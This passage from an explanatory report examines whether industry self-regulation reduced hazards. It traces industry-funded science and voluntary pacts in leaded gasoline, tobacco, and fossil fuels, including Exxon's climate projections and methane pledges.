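| Does it cost members something? | Yes: ventilation, closed equipment, medical checks | Very little, since the average was far below the maximum |
| Does someone check? | Plant doctors, and state officials where a state adopted the rules | Ethyl reported the average itself |
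| Does a breach have a consequence? | For the worker, yes; for the company, only if a state enforced the rules | No stated penalty |
| Does the hazard fall? | Probably | No |

The protection of workers was somewhere between substantive and symbolic. Kovarik concludes that the partners decided to improve conditions in the refineries, but he gives no figures for poisonings after 1926. The companies were also not solely responsible for this protection, since New Jersey had shut the Bayway plant and federal officials wrote the draft regulations. The limit on lead in fuel gave the public only symbolic protection, and the companies adopted no other rule to reduce the lead people breathed from exhaust.

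This contrast fits the claim about acknowledgment, but cost and reputation explain it just as well. A company could protect its workers and keep selling the additive, but the only sure way to keep lead out of exhaust was to stop selling it. Worker poisonings were also a greater threat to a company's reputation, because newspapers put men in straitjackets on their front pages and not the slow build-up of lead in children.

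### Kehoe's argument

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati, took over the study of how exhaust affected the public. His university laboratory was named after Charles Kettering, GM's head of research. Its staff had studied the additive since 1924 and had reported to Ethyl, according to Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak's *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*. The 1926 committee had wanted public money for further research. Kehoe reasoned that because the committee had seen no immediate danger, the industry should pay instead, under the supervision of the Public Health Service.

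Kovarik sets out Kehoe's position in four steps:

1. People absorb lead naturally, from food and water above all.
2. The body can cope with it, because it excretes about as much as it takes in.
3. Below a certain threshold, lead does no harm.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

Kehoe looked for the threshold by having people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. He put it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children, the levels at which he thought noticeable symptoms began. Doctors used those figures to diagnose lead poisoning for decades.

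Some evidence supported the first step. The 1926 investigators had found lead in men who never used leaded gasoline, and in every sample from ten government laboratory employees with no known exposure. If everyone carries some lead, finding it in a driver doesn't show that it came from gasoline or that it is hurting him.

What made the position so hard to dislodge was the rule of proof that went with it, under which the fuel stayed on sale until its critics demonstrated harm. Such a rule is defensible when independent scientists are looking for the harm and have the money to find it. Here the industry paid for nearly all the research, and one laboratory did most of it. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to have a subject to itself. Outsiders could also run into trouble. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems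 in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research funds and, when he declined, threatened to sue, and his research did not continue. (Cigarette companies later paid for science that kept doubt alive in much the same way.)

Because the evidence was all in one place, the public could learn very little from a lack of proof. Kehoe may well have believed his argument, but his employer had no reason to pay anyone to look for the kind of harm his threshold ruled out.

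### Patterson and Needleman

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to date the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from air, water, clothing and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. After learning to exclude it, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he published an estimate that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

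This challenged the first step of Kehoe's argument. Kehoe had taken the lead in everybody's body to be natural, but it showed only that exposure was common. Patterson also criticised the threshold as an opinion without evidence. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and thought it badly wrong, but favoured publication so that others could demolish it. In 1966 the two men gave opposing testimony to a Senate committee. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job after oil industry members of his institute's board of visitors pressured his dean. His later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments confirmed that lead had risen steeply since the industrial revolution.

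Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural, but whether it hurt people who seemed healthy was a medical question. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, found a better way to study it by measuring lead in children's teeth, which store it for years, while blood tests mostly reflect recent exposure. In work that Kovarik dates to 1974, Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren. After they allowed for social class and other factors, every measure of school performance got worse as lead in the teeth rose. These children were not visibly ill, so a threshold based on symptoms would have missed the damage.

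A study of this kind shows an association, and the industry's scientists argued that some unmeasured factor could explain it. In 1982 one of them accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 the National Institutes of Health opened an inquiry after a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. Investigators cleared him both times, and researchers in other countries had meanwhile found the same pattern. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* summarises the current medical view that no level of lead is safe.

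### How the lead came out

In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which required 90% cuts in three car pollutants other than lead. GM preferred to achieve these cuts with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system. Lead ruins the converter's platinum surfaces, so new cars would need unleaded fuel regardless of the dispute over children's health.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted to limit lead on health grounds, and in February 1972 it proposed doing so without waiting for irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, and few published studies backed those who did. Half a century of industry-funded research had left regulators with little independent work to cite.

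The EPA's 1973 rules required refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline from 2.2 grams a gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, when appeal judges called the rules "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and that the EPA could regulate this fuel without first meeting Kehoe's burden of proving actual harm. The phase-down took longer than planned, but the limit reached 0.1 grams in 1986, and leaded fuel for road vehicles was banned in 1996.

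The average blood lead level of American children under six was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s. That was well below Kehoe's safety threshold of 60, but by the early 1990s officials were treating 10 as the level of concern. By 1996 the average had fallen 78%, to 3.6. Removing lead from gasoline was probably not the only cause, but blood lead fell in a similar way in many other countries as they did the same.

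Elsewhere, manufacturers resisted the phase-out of leaded gasoline almost to the end. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study of New Zealand, describes advertisements by the additive maker Octel that linked unleaded gasoline to cancer and called lead "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar, and salt". The last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021.

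Voluntary action accounts for very little of the fall in blood lead. The 1925 suspension kept the additive out of production for more than nine months, and the limit per gallon was too loose to matter. GM's catalytic converters contributed much more, but car makers fitted them to comply with a statute. GM had also sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after at least four years of work on converters, so it no longer earned anything from the additive when it began building cars that couldn't use it. Ethyl, which still earned money from the additive, went to court.

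## What did the cigarette companies' voluntary codes achieve?

While Robert Kehoe was arguing that leaded gasoline could stay on sale until someone proved it harmful, cigarette companies took up much the same defence. By 1953 several scientists had linked the rise in lung cancer to smoking, and newspapers had widely reported experiments on mice. That December the presidents of five American companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco) met to plan a joint response. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

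The company presidents agreed to answer the scientists together, and that no company would try to win customers by suggesting its cigarettes were less dangerous than a rival's. This was self-regulation in a sense, since competitors made the rule for one another, but it discouraged them from competing to make a safer product.

### The Frank Statement and what the companies knew

On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They were aiming at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the tobacco industry's archives. The companies wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and that they accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility". They made three pledges, which PBS reproduces:

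1. They would help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".
2. They would set up a joint group for this purpose, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.
3. A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, with advice from a board of scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business.

The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Through the council and special accounts, the cigarette companies paid for research programmes that their lawyers directed and designed to produce favourable results. The companies then cited the conclusions as if the scientists were independent.

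Much of this came out in a lawsuit the federal government brought in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for more than 50 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, she found that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. The department was arguing against the companies, but their lawyer told the appeal judges that the companies hadn't challenged any of her findings of fact.

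In Kessler's account, the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. So in 1954 a company could fairly say that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer. It's much harder to defend telling smokers that cigarettes were harmless when the companies knew the smoke contained carcinogens.

For more than forty years, the companies went on publicly calling it an "open question" whether smoking causes disease. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that this position gave smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke. The companies were disputing the hazard at the second of the four levels, even though their own research gave them good reason to concede the point. If privately knowing about a hazard were enough to make firms police one another, we would expect the cigarette companies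 to have begun long before 1964.

### The advertising code of 1964

After the Surgeon General's report in January 1964, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, held hearings on requiring health warnings. Within a month of the hearings, the companies announced a voluntary Cigarette Advertising Code. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they wanted to show Congress and the public that they could regulate themselves and that the FTC was an obstacle.

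The code banned positive health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer it and let him fine violators up to $100,000. According to *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996), his office was supposed to screen every cigarette advertisement before it appeared.

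The cigarette companies' advertising code was stronger on paper than the chemical makers' Responsible Care program was in its early years, but it does badly on the four tests of substantive self-regulation.

The code's ban on health claims cost the companies little, because they had agreed in 1953 not to compete over whose cigarettes were less dangerous. The government had also acted against such claims, and *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) links their end to advertising guides that the FTC issued in 1955. The rule on youth could have cost the companies much more, because they needed new smokers to replace those who died or quit. But it applied to advertisements aimed at young people, and a commercial with adult actors could appeal to a fifteen-year-old without openly targeting him. EBSCO describes the code's limits as difficult to interpret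 and enforce.

Meyner's power to fine companies would have mattered only if they expected him to use it, and there is no well-documented case of a company paying a fine under the code. The companies he policed had hired him, and a member that disliked his rulings could leave.

The code doesn't seem to have ended marketing to young people. ASH's *10th Anniversary of Landmark Ruling* (2016) quotes Kessler's finding, "beyond any reasonable doubt", that the companies had marketed to people aged 21 and under. Even if the companies had complied fully, the main hazard would have remained, because the code did nothing to make cigarettes less deadly for the adults who smoked them.

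Companies that denied the hazard could agree to the code partly because it dealt with young people. A company can say that smoking is a habit for adults, like drinking, without admitting that it makes anyone ill. The youth rule let the companies appear responsible while they continued to dispute that smoking causes cancer. Richards and colleagues report that for the next 32 years the industry cited the code as evidence that it promoted tobacco responsibly.

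British experience was similar. A 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective (*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress in reducing commercially*). They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. After one British agreement to restrict marketing to children, researchers documented that children were still widely exposed to tobacco marketing.

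### Why the companies gave up television

Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, but it also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. As that bar was about to expire, the industry agreed to stop advertising on television and radio. Congress wrote the ban on broadcast advertising into law, effective 2 January 1971.

The political scientist Gideon Doron argued in 1979 that cigarette companies, which still denied the hazard, benefited from giving up television advertising, despite the apparent expense. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials had also had to give time to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption was falling. The advertising ban ended both the commercials and this obligation. Consumption then began to rise, although other causes may have contributed.

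The ban may also have helped the companies by ending costly competition between them. Suppose two companies each spend $50 million a year on commercials that mostly take customers from each other. Both would save money if both stopped, but a company that stopped alone would risk losing customers to the other. A law that bans both from advertising on air removes that risk, and it makes it harder for a newcomer to introduce a rival brand.

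The broadcast ban doesn't refute the claim that firms must acknowledge a hazard before they regulate it, because a statute enforced the ban and, if Doron is right, the ban didn't reduce smoking. It does show that companies can accept a strict rule about a product they call harmless if the rule saves them money.

### An understanding not to do research

The companies also reportedly had an understanding that none of them would do biological research on its own cigarettes in its own laboratories, for instance by testing smoke on animals. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*, a wiki article that collects internal documents and testimony, gives this evidence:

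| Year | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Memo by Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research | He believed that some rivals had increased their in-house biological studies "in spite of previous arrangements", and wanted Philip Morris to do its own |
| 1976 | British American Tobacco document | The company opted out so that it could market low-tar cigarettes better |
| 1980 | Philip Morris list of subjects to avoid | The list included new tests for carcinogens and attempts to relate human disease to smoking |
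| 1981 | Report by Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds | Philip Morris had kept animal laboratories on its premises for at least three or four years |
| 2002 | Testimony of William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist | Colleagues and superiors had told him that manufacturers agreed not to do such research on cigarettes as sold |

This evidence is indirect. Farone was repeating what others had told him, and Colby called the agreement "alleged". But the documents come from several companies over many years and are fairly consistent. Cancer Research UK's *Big tobacco firms guilty of racketeering rules US court* (2006) also reports that the trial before Kessler revealed a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies. There is stronger evidence for her finding about the 1953 meeting, that the companies agreed not to compete over whose product was less risky.

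Government lawyers argued that the companies avoided in-house research partly so they would not have to answer public questions about the diseases smoking causes. Research they never did also could not produce results for plaintiffs' lawyers to find. But research could help each company design products and answer critics, so members were tempted to cheat, as in other pacts among rivals, and apparently some did. They also watched one another, and Colby reported that the news about Philip Morris's laboratories had gone to "all concerned".

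The agreements worked against safety because they removed a commercial reward for reducing harm. Ordinarily, a company that made a less dangerous cigarette could advertise it, and its rivals would have to improve their own products or lose customers. SourceWatch mentions Project XA, an attempt by the smaller company Liggett to develop a "safer cigarette" that would have threatened the agreements if it had reached the market. But competition over health can also mislead smokers. Companies promoted "light" and low-tar brands as less harmful, and Kessler found that they had known for decades that these brands didn't meaningfully reduce the risk.

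The cigarette companies could also sustain joint action. They paid more than $600 million over four decades for the Tobacco Institute, their public voice, and their chief executives sat on its executive committee. That committee considered it "of prime importance that the industry maintain a united front". The companies had money, a central body and ways of monitoring each other, which they used to protect sales, so an inability to organise doesn't explain the lack of effective safety rules.

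### Programmes to stop children smoking

From the 1980s, tobacco companies also paid for programmes to discourage children from smoking. Landman, Ling and Glantz examined these programmes in 2002 using the industry's internal documents, which lawsuits had made public. They concluded that companies used the programmes to fight taxes, smoke-free laws and limits on marketing, and found no evidence that the programmes reduced smoking among young people. The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults and left out its health dangers.

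Other studies of internal documents reached similar conclusions. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, an article on Philip Morris, lists the purposes researchers have identified for the programmes: improving the industry's image, winning allies among policymakers, pushing public health advocates aside and providing a defence in court. The programmes could also divert money from campaigns that confronted the industry directly.

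*Harmful Marketing* describes an American campaign that was supposed to help parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to youth, and collected endorsements from doctors and legislators. According to the article, the companies never meant the campaign to reach parents and used it to reassure politicians that regulation was unnecessary.

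The tobacco industry planned the same approach in Lebanon, where the health ministry discussed an advertising ban in 2000. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan to offer voluntary limits on marketing and work with the ministry on youth smoking prevention, which the planners hoped would "put the matter to bed" for many years.

In their defence, the companies say they don't want children to smoke and are helping to prevent it. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* lists measures by Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, such as grants to youth organisations and the We Card programme, under which shops check customers' ages. Checking ages could reduce sales to children if shops do it properly. A programme could also work even if a company adopted it for political reasons.

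*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential* reports that studies found the tobacco industry's youth programmes either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. One possible reason is that telling teenagers smoking is only for adults makes it more attractive to them.

### Liggett breaks ranks

Until March 1996, the cigarette companies made a practice of fighting health claims in court and never settling. That month Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, broke with the others and settled a class action and lawsuits by five states. The states wanted the industry to repay what they had spent on treating sick smokers.

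Liggett went further in March 1997, when it settled with 22 states. It publicly admitted that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had marketed to minors. It also promised to help the states against the other companies and to hand over internal documents. The other companies went to court to stop Liggett from releasing documents they considered confidential to their joint defence.

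Liggett had strong financial reasons to admit in 1997 that smoking was hazardous. It sold only about 2% of American cigarettes, so a large verdict could have ruined it, and fighting every case was expensive for a company its size. The admission protected it from some of those claims. No change in the science explains why Liggett alone accepted the hazard that year, so its admission looks more like a result of its legal position than of new beliefs.

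Liggett kept some advantages for years. Under the industry's later settlement with the states, it had to pay only on sales above a set share of the market. Kessler left it out of the *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* in 2006 because, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, it had withdrawn from the conspiracy in 1997. At least one rival was also willing to do business with it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint*, Philip Morris agreed in January 1999 to buy several Liggett brands, including Chesterfield and L&M.

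### The settlement of 1998

Liggett's rivals had meanwhile begun negotiating. In June 1997 they and the states reached a proposed national settlement, but it needed an act of Congress and failed there the following year. In November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which sued to overturn the agreement, puts the cost at $240 billion in its statement *Corrupt Tobacco Settlement Deal Wins in Court, Appeal Likely*.

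Under the agreement the companies gave up cartoon advertising, most outdoor advertising, merchandise with cigarette brand names and paid placement of their products in films. They also had to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. Several of these rules, like the 1964 code, were meant to limit the appeal of cigarettes to young people, but the states could now take a company that broke them to court.

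The agreement was voluntary only in the narrow legal sense that the companies signed it. They did so to end the states' lawsuits, and public officials negotiated and enforced the terms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complained that 46 states had imposed a national regulatory scheme without the consent of Congress. Whether or not the agreement was unconstitutional, the institute fairly described the states as the regulators.

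Even binding rules left the companies room to adapt. In 1999 they spent $8.24 billion on advertising and promotion, 22.3% more than the year before, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China compared to Thailand*. The settlement still allowed newspaper advertising and direct mail, and spending on them rose by 73% and 63.8% respectively. By 2004 total spending was $14.15 billion. The appeal judges who reviewed Kessler's ruling concluded that the companies began to evade the settlement, and sometimes violate it, almost as soon as they had signed it.

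Liggett's admission probably helped bring about the settlement, because it gave the states documents, a cooperating defendant and a public confession to use against the other companies. It's hard to know how much it helped, since the states were already suing when Liggett settled and were obtaining the other companies' documents through the courts.

There is little sign that Liggett's admission changed the industry's own rules. The companies adopted no new code after it, and Liggett was too small to reduce the hazard much by restraining itself. The other companies did not fully follow its lead. Philip Morris's website acknowledged a medical consensus on the link between smoking and disease in 1999, after the settlement had resolved the states' claims. But Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* quotes her conclusion that, as of 2005, the defendants still did not admit the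 serious health effects they had recognised internally decades before.

The companies argued at trial that the alleged frauds had ended long ago and that the 1998 settlement made new ones unlikely, according to Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). Kessler disagreed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld her ruling on liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). An earlier appeal ruling had limited the remedies she could order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, and the companies escaped heavy financial penalties. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. After years of appeals, they first ran the corrections on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered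 Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports, twenty years after Liggett's admission.

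## What have fossil fuel companies agreed among themselves about climate change?

Fossil fuel companies add to global warming in two ways. Burning the coal, oil and gas they sell releases carbon dioxide, and their wells, mines and pipelines leak methane, the main ingredient of natural gas and the most harmful greenhouse gas after carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide is a hazard of the product, because it comes from using the fuel as intended. The leaks are a hazard of operations, like accidents on offshore drilling rigs, and a company can fix them without selling less fuel.

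The makers of leaded gasoline faced both kinds of hazard, but they disputed the harm from exhaust almost to the end, so we can't learn from them what an industry does about its product after accepting the science. Most of the large oil companies now accept that burning fossil fuels warms the climate, though some of them disputed it for years.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015 journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. Researchers later found that the American oil industry's main trade association had known of the possibility since the 1950s, and that Shell had known since at least the 1980s.

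In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon or at ExxonMobil, which Exxon and Mobil formed in 1999. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

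The researchers compared each of the 16 projections with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the projected and observed trends differed by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten met this test. A projection can also miss because it used a wrong estimate of future carbon dioxide emissions, even if it was right about how the climate works. When the researchers allowed for that, 12 met the test.

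ExxonMobil's projections showed average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, and the independent ones averaged 69%.

The comparison with other scientists is better evidence of what Exxon knew at the time than the accuracy of its forecasts, because nobody in 1982 could have known that a particular model would still look right in 2019. The comparison shows that Exxon had about as much information as anyone. Its scientists' ranges of uncertainty were only slightly wider than those of independent researchers, and these ranges ruled out the possibility that people were causing no warming.

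Five of the 12 documents with projections were published scientific papers, so the company didn't keep all of this secret. The sharper contrast is between what its scientists told managers and other scientists, and what the company told the public:

| Question | What the company's scientists reported | What the company or its chief executive said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Earth heading for an ice age? | 1977: carbon dioxide would make it hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 2001: people had worried about global cooling in the 1970s, and there was no consensus on long-term trends |
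| When could scientists detect warming caused by people? | 1979–1985: around the year 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limited what anyone could determine about the human role |
| How much does extra carbon dioxide matter? | 1982: a concentration of 600 parts per million would mean 1.3°C more warming than 450 | 2015: nobody really knew the difference, because "the models simply are not that good" |

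An internal Exxon memo of 1988 recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In public, the company disputed the hazard at each of the first three levels, though not strictly in order. In 1997 Lee Raymond, who later ran ExxonMobil, asked whether the Earth was really warming. In 2005 he argued for natural causes, including sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. The 2015 remark about models by his successor, Rex Tillerson, concerned the size of the harm.

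ExxonMobil's reply to the study appears to be a remark, quoted in the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, that the company's understanding of climate science had developed along with that of other scientists. The study found the same, but the remark doesn't explain why ExxonMobil's executives kept telling the public that the cause of warming was unknown. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, so they aren't neutral. But they worked from public archives and published papers, so anyone who doubts their figures can repeat the comparison.

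Like the cigarette companies, Exxon knew more than it admitted. But no company controlled the evidence on climate change the way Robert Kehoe's laboratory had controlled the evidence on leaded gasoline. Academic and government scientists could reach Exxon's conclusions independently, yet public doubt lasted for decades.

### BP and Shell break ranks

Companies had jointly opposed limits on greenhouse gases through a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, but BP and then Shell left it in the late 1990s. BP also set a target for its own emissions and let its business units trade emission allowances with one another.

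These defectors were much bigger than the cigarette maker Liggett, but no industry-wide limit on emissions followed, and BP's target applied only to BP. In 2013, ExxonMobil, which any serious pact would have needed, was still publicly questioning the cause of warming.

BP's emissions trading showed that a company could put a price on its own pollution without waiting for rivals or a law. But such a scheme covers only the emissions from producing fuel, so BP could have met any target for its own operations while its customers burned more oil and gas every year.

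### The utilities' Climate Challenge

Unlike oil companies, electric utilities burn the fuel themselves, so carbon dioxide is a hazard of their operations rather than of the product they sell. A power company can replace coal with gas, wind or nuclear power and still sell the same electricity. Power generation accounted for about 40% of American carbon dioxide emissions in 1998, so a strict rule among utilities would have reduced the main hazard.

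In 1993 President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration began considering a system of caps and tradable credits. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, worked with the US Department of Energy to create a voluntary alternative called Climate Challenge. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes it as an attempt to make regulation unnecessary. In 1996 the institute's president told the press that the utilities would continue with voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". He was arguing about who should act, which he could do without saying how dangerous he thought warming was.

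The government helped design Climate Challenge, so the programme was partly a bargain with a regulator rather than pure self-regulation. German industry associations made a similar bargain in 1995. They promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, and the German government signalled it would hold off on an energy tax.

Under Climate Challenge, each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but couldn't punish a utility that fell short, and any member could leave "without penalty". By the end, the department had signed 124 agreements with utilities that produced about 60% of the country's electricity in 1990. It announced in 1996 that their commitments totaled more than 44 million tonnes of carbon equivalent, almost half the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 environmental summit.

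Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities to find out whether those in the programme did better. Sixty-two had helped negotiate the terms and joined early, at a signing ceremony in March 1995 that Vice President Al Gore attended. Another 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out.

A simple comparison of members and non-members could mislead, since the utilities that joined might have been cleaner or dirtier to begin with. So the researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join, based on things like its size, political pressure in its state and its past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether that likelihood went with lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000. The results differed by when a utility joined:

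| Group | Companies | Emissions compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | Fell significantly more |
| Late joiners | 21 | No significant difference |
| All members together | 83 | No significant difference |

Early joiners came under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. More of them were among the largest sellers in their states, and more of them belonged to the trade association. They had already invested more in pollution controls. The Department of Energy had suggested that their cuts might earn them credit if Congress later imposed a cap.

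Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. Joining was a cheap way for them to avoid bad publicity. Nine months after the ceremony, an advocacy group listed Virginia Power among the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined.

The utilities with most to fear from lawmakers did the most, which fits the theory that firms restrain themselves to head off a law. The study didn't measure what managers believed about the climate, so belief may have mattered too. The early joiners might also have made some of their cuts without any programme, given how much they had already spent. The statistical method reduces that problem but probably doesn't remove it. The study also measured emissions per unit of electricity, so a utility could do well in it and still emit more in total by generating more.

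Climate Challenge does badly on the four tests of substantive self-regulation. Each utility chose how much participation would cost it, the department relied on members' own reports, members faced no penalty for failure, and membership as a whole made no detectable difference to emissions. The programme was symbolic, although some members made real cuts.

Free riders usually stay outside a pact, but here they could join it and share the credit. Delmas and Montes-Sancho ask why the early joiners tolerated this. One possible reason, which they take from Lenox's work, is that a voluntary programme needs many members to survive, so the members doing the work prefer idle partners to none. If the aim was to persuade Congress that no law was needed, a long list of signatories helped whether or not all of them cut their emissions.

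### Pledges to stop leaks

Oil and gas companies have since made joint commitments, mostly about methane. Earthworks, a campaign group that monitors oil and gas fields, says the industry has gone from denying climate change to promising to be part of the solution, but hasn't changed its actions.

The commitments come through three overlapping bodies. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative is a group of oil companies. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 is a reporting scheme under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, the newest, dates from 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, counts 56 companies in its figures for the charter's coverage.

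Companies that have promised to bring their methane emissions close to zero now produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, up from less than 20% in 2021, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026). But less than 10% of world production is covered by a company promise without a government pledge. The IEA concludes that most of the industry appears to be following governments.

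The commitments only partly pass the test of cost, because some of the cuts pay for themselves. The IEA estimates that fossil fuel operations released 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025. Companies could have avoided nearly 85 million tonnes of it with existing technology, for example by finding and repairing leaks or by capturing gas that escapes from tanks. More than 35 million of those tonnes could have been avoided at no net cost, because the captured gas was worth more than the equipment and labour. Cutting the other 50 million tonnes or so would cost more than the gas is worth, so keeping a promise to get close to zero methane emissions would cost a company some money.

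Outside checks are better than they were for Climate Challenge because satellites can now detect large leaks, and since 2022 a UNEP system has alerted governments and companies to them. If every country had dealt with the leaks detected in 2025 on the recommended schedule, oil and gas emissions would have been about 6 million tonnes lower. But satellites miss many smaller leaks and work poorly through cloud or over snow. For much of the rest, outsiders depend on what companies disclose, and Earthworks quotes the IEA's judgment that reporting on companies' plans still lags behind their stated ambitions. The news site Gas Outlook (2026) describes an investigation it co-published that found weaknesses in a leading programme that certifies gas as coming from careful producers.

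The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative measures its members' methane emissions as a share of the gas they sell, counting only emissions from the wells and other production sites they operate. This leaves out sites that a member partly owns but another company runs. The ratio can also fall while emissions stay the same, if production grows.

Something similar has happened worldwide. The IEA estimates that methane emissions per unit of oil and gas production have fallen by about 10% since 2019, but that rising output has cancelled the gain. Production of oil, gas and coal reached record highs in 2025, with no sign yet that their methane emissions are falling. The IEA's *Methane data and transparency continue to improve* (2025) had already called those emissions stubbornly high. Coverage more than doubled in four years, but methane emissions have hardly changed. The estimates are uncertain, however,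 and the newest commitments may need more time to work.

The commitments fall somewhere between symbolic and substantive self-regulation. They partly pass the tests of cost and checking, but total emissions have not visibly fallen. They are also voluntary, so a company that breaks one mainly risks criticism.

If companies could fix these leaks for free, cost alone doesn't explain why so many remain. Part of the reason may be who owns the wells. When a well is nearly exhausted, a large company often sells it to a smaller one that can't afford to upgrade old equipment. Some owners then keep the well barely running to put off the expense of closing it. In the United States, wells like these make up about 80% of active wells and provide less than 10% of production, yet they may emit up to a third of the methane from onshore oil and gas production. A large company can improve its own record by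 selling such a well, but the sale doesn't stop the leak.

### What governments add

Flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil wells, also wastes fuel that companies could sell. The IEA estimates that ending all flaring except in emergencies would make 100 billion cubic metres of gas available each year, and that cutting methane emissions from oil and gas would provide nearly as much again. For comparison, about 110 billion cubic metres of liquefied gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, before the conflict in the Middle East disrupted that trade.

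Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971 and added a tax on flaring and venting (releasing the gas unburned) in 2015. It now emits less methane per unit of oil and gas than any other country. If every country matched it, the world's methane emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than 90%. Norway's geology and modern offshore fields may explain some of its lead, but the ban came decades before the industry's joint commitments.

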